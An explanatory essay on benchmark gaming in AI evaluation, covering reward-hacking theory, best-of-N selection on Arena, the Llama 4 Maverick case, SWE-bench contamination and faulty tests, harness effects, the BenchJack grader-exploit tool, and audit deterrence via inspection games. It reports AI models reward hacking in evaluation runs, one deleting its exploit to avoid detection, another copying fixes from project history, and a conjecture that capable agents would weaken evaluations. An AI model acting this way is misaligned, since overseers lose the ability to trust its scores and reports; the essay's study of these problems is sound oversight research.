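In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) assume that an AI system's work has more qualities than the evaluation covers, and that the system responds partly to the evaluation and partly to what the principal really wants. They prove that the system never puts more than the ideal effort into the qualities left out and usually puts in less, so the overall result is worse than it could have been. The algebra would be the same for a developer dividing a fixed budget.

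For example, an agent might have 9 units of effort to divide among three equally valuable qualities, each of which improves with the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal division is 3, 3 and 3. If the evaluation covers two of them at their true value and drives half of the agent's behaviour, the agent chooses 4, 4 and 1. Total value falls by only about 4%, from 5.2 to 5, but the neglected quality falls by 42%. The theorem guarantees some loss, but not that it will be large. An overseer responsible for the neglected quality would have more reason to worry than one interested in the total.

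Wang and Huang's other main result is about AI agents that use tools, such as a web browser or a database. Each tool can go wrong by itself or in combination with another. If every pair matters, 10 tools give 10 + 45 = 55 things to check, and 100 tools give 100 + 4,950 = 5,050. An overseer who can run five checks per tool covers 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero as tools are added, provided that the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. This treats every combination as equally important. If most of the danger lies in a few combinations and the overseer knows which, 10% coverage could be enough.

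One of their corollaries wrongly states that an agent will put too much effort into any evaluated quality that earns more than its true value. Another quality may earn so much more that it draws the effort away. If the two evaluated qualities in the example earned 1.2 and 5 instead of 1 each, the first would get about 1 unit of effort, well below the ideal 3.

Wang and Huang label their most alarming claims as conjectures. They suggest that a sufficiently capable agent would stop working within the evaluation and put effort into weakening it, for instance by producing work that is harder to assess. Greater capability could then leave the principal worse off. Their argument relies on the assumption that evaluations cover less as agents become more capable, and the proof is missing a step. They report no experiments, but they propose giving the same model more tools and checking whether the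 qualities that nobody evaluates get worse.

### Picking the best of ten

A developer can publish the score of the highest-scoring of several model variants, just as it can publish the best of several runs. Suppose ten variants are equally good, and their scores vary independently by chance, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will be, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Publishing only that score therefore raises the reported result by about 1.54 × 2 = 3.1 points on average, even though the variant is no better than the others.

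Most of the gain comes from the first few variants. The best of two is expected to score 1.1 points above the average, the best of five 2.3, and the best of a hundred 5.0. Even small gains can decide a ranking. If a rival with an equally good model tests a single variant, the developer with ten will score higher ten times in eleven, because each of the eleven results is equally likely to be the highest. Even if the rival's model is truly 2 points better, the developer with ten variants will outscore it about two times in three.

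In practice, variants usually differ in quality too. If real differences and chance each account for half the variance in scores, about half of the 3.1 points will be real, and a retest on fresh questions should show this.

Something similar can happen in public arenas, which are websites where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine a ranking. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens if a developer enters identical copies of a model. Each copy collects its own votes and has its own chance of ranking high by luck, so the paper compares it to an extra lottery ticket. Every copy appears in the ranking, so the developer hides no results, unlike one that tests privately.

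An extra copy also changes the competition the other models face, which may help or hurt the developer. Hays and colleagues prove that this effect is small when there are many votes. Copies therefore help the developer when a model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first. Simulations based on data from Arena, the best-known of these sites, showed that one or a few copies could substantially improve some models' ranks. Small differences matter on Arena because the models are closely matched. At the time of the study, the top model won only 58% of votes against the model in twentieth place.

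The proposed remedy is to make each developer rank its own models. If the votes put a developer's second choice above its first, both get the lower of the two scores. A lucky copy then helps only if the developer ranked it first. This limits how much a developer can gain from copies, and the limit shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so four times as many votes halve it. The remedy applies only to models in the ranking, so it wouldn't reveal nine variants that a developer had tested privately and dropped.

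### Why an honest developer may follow

Competition raises what a developer can earn by gaming. Suppose two equally good developers share a market worth $100 million a quarter. If both are honest, each sells $50 million. If one spends $5 million on gaming, it looks better and sells $70 million, leaving $30 million for the honest one. It gains $15 million for the quarter, provided nobody finds out. If customers switched more readily and it sold $90 million, it would gain $35 million. A developer without rivals could win over only people who would otherwise have bought nothing, so it would normally gain less.

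The honest developer now has $30 million but could have $45 million if it also gamed the score, since equal scores would split the market again. Each developer earns more by gaming, whatever the other does, but if both game, each ends up with $5 million less than if both had stayed honest. Developers face the same pressure with danger scores, because a rival with an equally dangerous model and a weaker test may be able to release first.

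Sceptical customers don't necessarily help. If they know that developers typically add 3 points to their scores, they will subtract 3 from every score they see, which makes an honest developer's model look worse than it is. The honest developer can avoid this only by proving that it didn't inflate its score, which is hard to do without letting somebody inspect its records.

Haupt and colleagues extend their model to two identical developers competing for a larger and a smaller prize, and find that each one's effort rises in proportion to the gap between the prizes. Effort in their model means real improvement, but the incentive would apply equally to gaming. Market forces can also discourage gaming. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents that divert computing power towards a proxy score, and prices restrain them because useful work becomes more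 valuable as it becomes scarcer. But those agents care about their firm's profits and gain no customers from the proxy score, whereas a developer gains customers from a high benchmark score.

### When preparing for the test builds the ability

Strong rewards can be harmless, or even useful, if measured and unmeasured work support each other. Holmstrom and Milgrom's same formula allows for this. In the two-task example, changing the last term of the developer's payoff from −½*t*₁*t*₂ to +½*t*₁*t*₂ means that effort on one task makes the other easier. If each unit of work is worth 2 to the developer for other reasons, instead of 6, the developer again starts with 4 units of each. As the reward rises from 0 to 3 to 6, unmeasured work rises from 4 to 6 to 8, and the value to the overseer rises from 16 to 26 to 36. The best reward is 1 + 3 × ½ = 2.5, which is more than the measured work alone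 is worth, because rewarding measured work also increases unmeasured work. A reward above 2.5 still adds value for the overseer, but the extra burden on the developer exceeds the added value.

With some AI tests, a developer can hardly raise the score without improving the model. A developer whose model solves open Erdős problems, such as those in Epoch AI's benchmark, has built a model that can do new mathematics, whatever its motive. If a developer lowers a model's danger score by keeping material about pathogens out of the training data, the model may really be less dangerous. Even so, work on mathematics can take engineers away from work on safety, so a good test of one ability doesn't guarantee a good outcome overall.

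Developers also have a reason to raise the score in whatever way is easiest, even when an honest way exists. A programming benchmark might encourage real improvement for years and then stop once its answers appear online, even if the test and the reward stay the same. An overseer that watched only the score would see no difference. In both versions of the two-task example, the expected score rises from 4 to 8 to 12, but the value to the overseer falls by a quarter in one version and more than doubles in the other.

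## Gaming observed in AI benchmarks

A benchmark score can rise because a developer improved its model or only because it prepared the model for the test, so evidence of gaming has to come from outside the score. Researchers have looked for it by tracking unreleased models on a leaderboard, writing new questions, checking how much of the old ones models have memorized, and attacking the software that grades the answers. They have found many inflated or unreliable scores, but very little proof that anyone at a developer meant to mislead.

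### A model made for the leaderboard

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4, a family of downloadable models. One of them, Maverick, did well on the voting site Chatbot Arena (now Arena), but Meta had entered a different version from the one it released. LMArena, which ran the site, said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entered version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

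LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons that users had voted on. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the customised model consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers in these comparisons, with frequent emoticons. LMArena ranked the version that Meta had released below several older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a social media post that put the released version in 32nd place.

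LMArena could make this comparison because Meta had let people download the released model. If Meta had offered it only through its own servers, LMArena would have had to trust Meta about which version it was testing.

Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test sets. VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs* reports that he blamed the uneven quality users noticed on hurried implementation. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Both men could be right, since a developer can enter its best variant for each test without training any variant on the answers.

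LeCun's remark is the closest thing to an admission of intent in any of these cases. He was leaving to found his own company and was openly critical of Meta, so it would be better to have the test records as well. But his remark fits what LMArena found, and the practice he described is gaming in the strict sense, because no model that customers could download had all of the published scores.

### Private tests and published scores

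Meta had tested many more versions on Chatbot Arena than the one it entered publicly. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied records of about 2 million Chatbot Arena votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025, in which they could identify unreleased models. Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google tested 10 on the main leaderboard. A developer could release the best-scoring variant and withdraw the others without publishing their scores.

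How much this raises a score is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants of differing quality and found that the best of 20 would score about 50 points above the average. (One of the paper's summaries gives about 100 points for ten variants.) LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the size of this effect depends on how widely the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

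On Arena's scale, a model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of votes, and one with an 11-point lead wins just under 52%. The top model at one point won only 58% of votes against the model in twentieth place, so 50 points would be nearly the whole gap between them, and even 11 points could move a model up a few places.

The two estimates differ partly because LMArena counts only chance variation in scores, which fresh votes remove, while the simulation also includes lasting differences between variants. LMArena thinks it is good for developers to find the variant that people like best. That is a fair defence if the reader of the score wants to know what voters like, but overseers and customers often read the score as a measure of general ability. A variant that wins votes with long answers and emoticons will keep winning them, so fresh votes would have confirmed the customised Maverick's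 high score.

Singh and colleagues also tried private testing themselves. They entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. LMArena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. It was, but a developer can exploit that noise by publishing only its better result. The stronger objection is that one pair of identical copies can't show how much developers typically gain.

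Private testing gives a developer data as well as scores, because a developer that hosts its own model receives every question Arena users send to it. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 fixed questions. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that an AI model grades the ArenaHard answers, so the result doesn't show that human voters would agree. Singh and colleagues rely on a 98.6% correlation between the ArenaHard and Arena rankings. As with Baker's performance measures, that correlation might not hold once developers train for one of the rankings.

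Both sides had an interest in the argument, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own rules. Singh and colleagues believe only favoured developers knew they could test many variants, and they found no private models from academic labs. LMArena says it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could use it, subject to capacity. If so, the developers selected their results in a way the site allowed. Willison complained that LMArena's response left out the most interesting point, which was that such a rule encourages developers to game the ranking.

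Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit developers to, for example, three private variants at a time. LMArena made the weaker promise that, if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. The policy LMArena (2025) published in September restricts the leaderboard to generally available models. That should prevent a repeat of the Maverick entry, but it doesn't reveal how many variants a developer tried first.

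### Questions that models have seen before

A developer can also inflate a score by training on the test, on purpose or by accident. Researchers use the term "contamination" for test material in the training data. An early way to look for it was to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, a standard set of school arithmetic problems. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new set, GSM1k, and several families of models did worse on it than on GSM8k at almost every size.

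Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's questions tended to have larger drops in score on the new questions. The relationship was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorization probably explains only part of the gap. A developer could also have trained on many questions of the same type, or the new questions could have been slightly harder for some models. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and results on school arithmetic are weak evidence about today's frontier systems.

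More recent evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults from 12 public software projects. OpenAI selected the faults in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on them in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each fault for up to 15 turns. Because GPT-5 had been given the correct repair, another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

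All three models had memorized details of some bugs. Claude reproduced a code comment word for word. Gemini reproduced a fix, including the line numbers, after GPT-5 gave it only the bug's ID.

The recited repairs are good evidence of contamination at three companies, but not of intent, because developers train on public code and these repairs had been public for years. They also don't show how much of any score came from memory, since a model may remember a repair it could have worked out anyway. OpenAI recommends that developers filter their training data for canary strings, which are markers that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can exclude those files from training. An auditor who could read the filtering records would learn whether a developer had tried to keep the test out, which bears much more directly on intent than anything the model can recite.

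### Tests that reject correct answers

OpenAI also complained that many of SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests were faulty. Its staff took the 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The engineers judged 59.4% of the problems materially flawed. In 35.5%, the tests required details that were not in the task description, such as a particular name for a new function. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not part of the task.

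These faults make models look worse than they are, without any action by developers. They affect about 82 of the 500 problems. A model that solved every other problem but none of these would score 83.6%, and the best published score when OpenAI reported was 80.9%. A developer whose model scores close to 83.6% can raise its score only slightly through honest improvement.

Contamination helps a model more when the tests check for a requirement that the problem doesn't state, because a model that has seen the original repair knows the requirement. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers thought nearly impossible. On one of them, the tests required an option that a later version of the software had introduced, and the model's reasoning text showed that it remembered this option. If all 31 solutions came from memory, they would have added 6.2 points to the score,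 though some may have been lucky guesses.

OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), while a separate group of engineers found 249 (34.1%). Most of the problems again involved overly strict tests or vague instructions, but this time some tests were also too lenient and passed incomplete repairs. The engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

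The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, no more than 72.6% are sound, so models must have passed many broken ones. Lenient tests explain part of this. For the rest, models may have guessed or remembered what the tests required, and the score doesn't show which.

A valid test can still measure less than its readers assume. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR paid four maintainers of three of the software projects to review AI-written repairs for 95 of the SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers would not have accepted many of the repairs that passed the automatic tests. A customer who took the score as the share of usable repairs would have been too optimistic, even if nobody had gamed the benchmark.

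### The same model in two harnesses

Scores also change when the model and the questions stay the same. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching only the harness changes scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes one model whose score on a set of multiple-choice science questions varied from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. Common testing packages differ in how they word the questions and how much randomness they allow in the answers.

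Independent testers change their harnesses too. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI made major improvements to its harness in February 2026 and runs only 484 of the 500 problems. Differences between its newer scores and its older ones, or a developer's, may therefore reflect the harness as much as the model.

The largest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules as it plays. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published scores from the ARC-AGI series with their models in 2025. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, at a cost of $19,000.

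The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit. This difference in harness affected the score more than how long the model reasoned. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points higher than in the Standard harness at the maximum setting.

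OpenAI had argued for these features before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. On the official leaderboard, no frontier model had got past the first level of that game.

Neither result for Astra looks like gaming. ARC Prize published both with their costs, and a customer whose product uses the same features can reasonably expect the higher performance. But a misleading comparison spread after the launch, setting Astra's 99.9% against the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage made this mistaken comparison.

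The lower score is more troubling for an overseer worried about danger. If ARC-AGI-3 had tested for a harmful ability, the official harness would have understated that ability by 37 points, even if the developer had been honest.

### Graders that a program can fool

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a tool that searches for ways to score well on AI agent benchmarks without doing the tasks. It works out how a benchmark runs and marks its tasks, searches for known types of flaw, and writes a program to exploit them. The program can use only information and actions available to a model taking the test. BenchJack got nearly perfect scores on nine out of ten popular benchmarks without solving a single task, and it listed 219 separate flaws.

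Many of these flaws come from letting the model work in the same environment as the grader, where it can interfere with the marking or find the answers. Wang and colleagues then used BenchJack to repair benchmarks by alternately attacking and patching them. On four benchmarks with sound basic designs, the share of tasks that BenchJack could cheat on fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and on two it reached zero within three rounds.

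These results show that a model could cheat on the nine benchmarks, but not whether any model has. A perfect score on one of them doesn't prove any ability by itself, though most published scores may still have been earned without cheating. Somebody has to read the transcripts to check, and Wang and colleagues warn that automatic detectors often miss this kind of cheating.

*Costly Audits and Cheap Benchmark Scores in the Oversight of Frontier AI* cites some real cases. METR saw reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in more than 30% of evaluation runs, and Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview describes a model that deleted its exploit after running it, to avoid detection. Neither report shows a developer gaming a score, but a third case comes closer. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 published a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had exploited a faulty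 test, getting about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the repairs from the project's history. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61%, although it might have solved some of those problems without copying. It isn't clear whether the developers knew how the model had got its answers.

### What the known cases leave out

None of these studies estimates how common deliberate gaming is. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) think that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, and perhaps impossible, to prove. The number of known cases is a poor guide because nobody knows what share of cases comes to light. Five known cases would suggest about ten in total if outsiders detect half of all cases, but about a hundred if they detect one in twenty.

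The known cases are probably not typical. Outsiders caught Meta partly because they could download the released model, and they could count its private variants because Arena is open to the public. A developer that tests variants on its own computers and never releases the weights leaves outsiders much less to find. A higher number of known cases among open developers might therefore only reflect closer scrutiny.

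All of these inflated scores also concern abilities that developers want to advertise. None of the cases involves a developer lowering a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities. Their absence might mean that such gaming is rare, or only that ordinary use seldom exposes it.

Unreliable scores can also arise without cheating. OpenAI's two audits mostly found faulty marking, which often lowers scores, and public code gets into training data without anyone planning it. The evidence that a large developer has deliberately gamed benchmarks is arguably limited to Llama 4 and some private testing that the site allowed. There is much stronger evidence that developers could game benchmarks without being found out.

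### Private and refreshed tests

A benchmark maker can keep its questions private or replace them regularly so that the developer can't prepare the answers. Either method is a cheap form of audit, though not a free one. OpenAI recommends having experts write tasks privately and trained reviewers mark the results, as in its own GDPval benchmark, but calls this approach resource-intensive.

Newer questions seem to reduce contamination. When OpenAI used its questioning method on SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. This comparison comes from only one developer. The newer tasks were also still public, so a private set might reduce contamination further.

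Fresh tests must be large to detect small drops in score. If a model gets about 80% on both an old and a new set of 1,000 questions, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 1.8 points from chance alone, so a drop of 8 points would be convincing but a drop of 2 would not. With 100 questions in each set, the standard deviation is 5.7 points, and even a drop of 8 could easily be due to chance. The new questions must also be as difficult as the old ones, which is hard to guarantee for long programming tasks.

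Keeping a test private is hard. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI and Epoch AI kept OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath secret until OpenAI announced the results of its o3 model. The two organizations had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. Branford and Kraft think the deal undermines the whole point of evaluation. That goes too far without evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but readers of the o3 score should have known about the deal. Even without such a deal, anyone who tests a closed model normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers, so each use makes a private test a little less private.

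Secrecy also makes a benchmark's mistakes harder to find. OpenAI's engineers could identify the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because the problems, tests and correct fixes were public. If a third of a private benchmark were broken, developers would see only disappointing scores, and outsiders would have to trust its owner to check.

Keeping a test secret also doesn't make the harness matter less. ARC Prize obtained both of Astra's scores on its Semi-Private set, and they still differed by 37 points. Private and refreshed tests have probably narrowed the gap that comes from remembered answers, but there is no comparable evidence that they have narrowed the gaps that come from the harness or from selecting results.

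The owner of a private test can choose the harness, count the attempts and publish every result, because developers have to come to it for a score. Chatbot Arena had this power in 2025. It received new questions from its users every day and controlled who could enter, but it still let Meta test 27 model variants in private.

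## Theory: how rare an audit can be and still deter

A developer that could game a benchmark with little risk of being caught may still stay honest if it would lose enough by being caught. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in these terms in a 1968 essay, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). He assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this view, offenders can have the same motives as other people and offend because they stand to gain more or lose less. The same reasoning gives a simple formula for how often an overseer has to audit.

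### The deterrence threshold

Suppose an overseer decides by lottery each quarter whether to audit a developer, and the developer can't predict the result. Suppose also that auditors can find only the current quarter's gaming, although in practice they may be able to look further back.

A developer that games earns *g* for the quarter. The overseer audits with probability *q*, the audit rate, and an audit finds the gaming with probability *d*. The developer then loses *F*, which covers fines, forfeited gains, lost sales and damage to its reputation. Its average loss is *qdF*, so gaming doesn't pay if

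*qdF* ≥ *g*, or *q* ≥ *g*/(*dF*).

The lowest audit rate that satisfies this condition, *g*/(*dF*), is the deterrence threshold. If *g* is $10 million, *F* is $200 million and *d* is 0.5, the threshold is 10/(0.5 × 200) = 0.1. Auditing in one quarter out of ten, or once every two and a half years on average, is enough. If each audit costs $1 million, the overseer would spend an average of $400,000 a year on each developer, compared with $3 million a year to audit all of a developer's major releases, at about three a year.

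An audit rate of one in ten is enough to cancel the expected gain from gaming, even though a developer that gamed every quarter would run only a 5% risk of discovery each time. Auditors would catch it after 20 quarters on average. By then it would have earned 20 × $10 million = $200 million, which is exactly what it would lose.

Rare audits deter only if the penalty is many times the gain. With *F* at $40 million, the threshold rises to 10/(0.5 × 40) = 0.5, or an audit every other quarter. With *F* at $15 million, it rises above 1, so the developer would profit from gaming even if the overseer audited every quarter. A higher gain also raises the threshold. In the earlier example of two competing developers, gaming was worth $35 million a quarter when customers switched readily. At that gain, the overseer would have to audit in 35% of quarters even with a penalty of $200 million.

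An overseer rarely knows *g*, which differs between developers. Auditing often enough to deter the most tempted developer could cost more than that developer's gaming does. Becker's approach allows for this. Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* that it implies an optimal amount of crime, the amount that minimises society's total loss from offences and from fighting them.

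In the formula, halving the audit rate and doubling the penalty leaves deterrence unchanged, but this may not hold in practice. Becker mentions that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of conviction affects offending more than the severity of the punishment does. A developer that strongly dislikes risk would instead fear a rare but ruinous penalty more than a smaller, more likely one. A struggling company that needs a good score to survive might hardly care about the size of the penalty, since it can't lose more than it has.

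### When the overseer can change its mind

The deterrence threshold is the audit rate needed to deter violations, but an overseer may not want to audit that often once developers behave well. Game theorists study this problem with inspection games. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control analysis in the 1960s and describes its spread to accounting and environmental surveillance. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation produced an early model in 1962.

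In a simple version, the developer decides each quarter whether to game the benchmark and the overseer decides whether to audit, without seeing each other's choice. An audit costs the overseer *c*, and catching gaming is worth *B*. The table lists the developer's payoff first, then the overseer's gain or loss from auditing.

| | Overseer audits | Overseer doesn't audit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer games | *g* − *dF*; *dB* − *c* | *g*; 0 |
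| Developer stays honest | 0; −*c* | 0; 0 |

Assume that *dF* is greater than *g* and *dB* is greater than *c*, so that the developer would be honest if it were sure of an audit, and the overseer would audit if it were sure of gaming. Neither side can then settle on a fixed choice. If the developer is always honest, the overseer saves money by not auditing. Without audits, the developer starts gaming. That makes audits worthwhile again, and once they resume, the developer becomes honest again.

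The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent. If the developer games with probability *p*, an audit brings the overseer *pdB* on average and costs *c*. The overseer is indifferent when these are equal, so

*p* = *c*/(*dB*).

The developer is indifferent when the audit rate equals the deterrence threshold, *g*/(*dF*). *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) uses a similar game, in which an inspection catches a violator only with some probability.

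With *d* at 0.5, *B* at 40 and *c* at 2, the developer games in 2/(0.5 × 40) = 10% of quarters. If an audit costs 5 instead, the developer games in 25% of quarters. If an audit costs more than 20, the overseer never audits and the developer always games. The next table changes one quantity at a time, starting from *g* = 10 and *F* = 200.

| Change | Audit rate | Quarters with gaming |
|---|---|---|
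| None (*c* = 2, *d* = 0.5, *B* = 40) | 10% | 10% |
| Audit cost rises to 5 | 10% | 25% |
| Penalty rises to 400 | 5% | 10% |
| Gain from gaming rises to 20 | 20% | 10% |
| Detection improves to 0.8 | 6% | 6% |

Expensive audits therefore lead to more gaming, even though the audit rate stays the same. The overseer will pay for a costlier audit only if it is more likely to find gaming, which requires gaming to be more common. Making audits cheaper would reduce gaming without increasing the audit rate.

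### Why a higher penalty may not reduce gaming

Doubling the penalty halves the audit rate in this game but leaves the amount of gaming unchanged. If gaming fell below 10%, audits would cost the overseer more than they were worth, so it would stop auditing and gaming would return. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) gives the general rule that, in simple inspection games, how often each side takes a risk depends only on the other side's payoffs. The penalty is part of the developer's payoff, so it changes only how often the overseer audits.

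This result depends on *B* staying the same when the penalty rises. If the overseer kept a $60 million fine for its own budget, the value of catching gaming would rise from 40 to 100, and gaming would fall from 10% to 4%. But the overseer would then profit from finding gaming, so courts and developers would have good reason to distrust its findings.

Laboratory experiments support only part of the theory. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies of inspection games by Heiko Rauhut and by Nosenzo and colleagues. Higher punishment reduced inspection, as the theory predicts. But offenders also responded to higher penalties, which in equilibrium should have no effect on them. A higher penalty might therefore reduce gaming by AI developers too, although developers, unlike laboratory participants, have legal departments and billions of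 dollars at stake.

Real developers and overseers may also not reach the equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a similar game between two AI models, one that answers questions and one that decides whether to check the answers. They point out that players who gradually adjust to each other can cycle instead of settling into an equilibrium. In AI oversight, a cycle might consist of a scandal, a burst of audits, a few quiet years and then cuts to the audit budget. Gaming could then be common for long periods even if its average rate was 10%.

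Agarwal and colleagues also trained a pair of small models to play these roles on programming tasks. With fixed rewards, the first model submitted wrong programs on about 60% of the tasks throughout. When a separate controller kept adjusting both models' rewards, that share fell from 62% to 29%. They ran each version only once, and the players were not companies, so the experiment is at most a hint that an overseer's incentives need regular adjustment.

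### Keeping to an audit rate

An overseer does much better if it can commit to an audit rate and keep to it even when nobody seems to be gaming. Michael Maschler studied a version of Dresher's game in which the inspector announces a rate and can't go back on it. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) generalises this version. The inspector commits to the same random inspections as in the game without commitment, but the other side now obeys the rules instead of sometimes breaking them.

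With commitment, the overseer in the example with an audit cost of 2 still audits in 10% of quarters, but gaming falls from 10% to zero. At exactly 10%, the developer is indifferent, so a cautious overseer would set the rate slightly higher. Suppose undetected gaming causes the overseer a loss of 40, and catching it prevents all of that harm. Without commitment, the overseer loses 3.8 a quarter to undetected gaming and 0.2 to audits, compared with only the 0.2 with commitment. Commitment also makes a higher penalty more useful, because the overseer can halve its audit rate without any gaming returning.

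Audits that deter gaming find nothing, so each quarter the overseer could skip the audit to save its cost. If developers expected that, they would start gaming. Agarwal and colleagues worry about the same problem with AI models, which may seem safe just as the incentive to monitor them weakens.

A run of clean audits is also weak evidence that deterrence is working. If 10% of quarters are audited, a developer can expect four audits in ten years. If it games in 10% of quarters and an audit finds gaming half the time, there is an 81% chance that all four will be clean. With five such developers, there is still a 36% chance that all twenty audits will be clean. The overseer can't easily tell from these results whether developers are honest, developers game occasionally or auditors are missing things, but a finance ministry looking for savings will probably assume that developers are honest.

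A law could fix the audit rate, or a body outside the overseer's control could run the lottery and pay for the audits in advance. Illinois will require developers to have a compliance audit every year from 2028, but not on an unpredictable date. Agarwal and colleagues describe another option from economic theory, which is to delegate auditing to a separate body with its own rewards. That body might keep auditing when the overseer would rather save money, but it could also collude with the developer.

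Deterrence also depends on how the overseer spreads its audits over time. In Dresher's game, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to use over a longer period. *Recursive Inspection Games* analyzes this case, and the inspector's commitment keeps the other side honest only while some inspections remain. An overseer that announced two audits for the year and used both by June would have no deterrent for the rest of the year. Holding a separate lottery every quarter avoids this, but the overseer then needs enough money for a year when the lottery selects more audits than expected.

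### Publishing the rate without the date

Committing to an audit rate works only if developers know the rate and believe it. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares disclosed and undisclosed audits for a different obligation, removing people's data from AI models when they ask. A company can use "machine unlearning" to reduce the influence of deleted data without retraining the whole model, but thorough unlearning makes the model less accurate, so the company has a reason to do it badly.

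In the model, the company chooses how much influence from the deleted data to leave, ε, and the auditor chooses how many tests to run, *m*. If any test fails, the company pays a fine and has to repeat the unlearning properly. In the simplest case, the auditor catches the company with probability 1 − *e*^(−*m*ε). With ε at 0.5, two tests catch the company 63% of the time and four catch it 86% of the time. The auditor either keeps the number of tests secret or announces it before the company acts.

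Lin and colleagues prove that announcing always gives the auditor a higher overall payoff, but this payoff includes income from fines as well as the company's compliance. An auditor that cares enough about the income, net of testing costs, will announce fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and the company will unlearn less thoroughly. If the auditor cares more about compliance, announcing doesn't weaken compliance. An overseer of frontier AI should therefore check how much gaming remains after disclosure, not just whether its own finances have improved.

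In simulations based on a small model that recognises handwritten digits, announcing raised the auditor's payoff by up to 563% and the company's by up to 41%. These percentages depend on how much weight the researchers gave to money and to compliance, so they are weak evidence of what a real regulator would gain.

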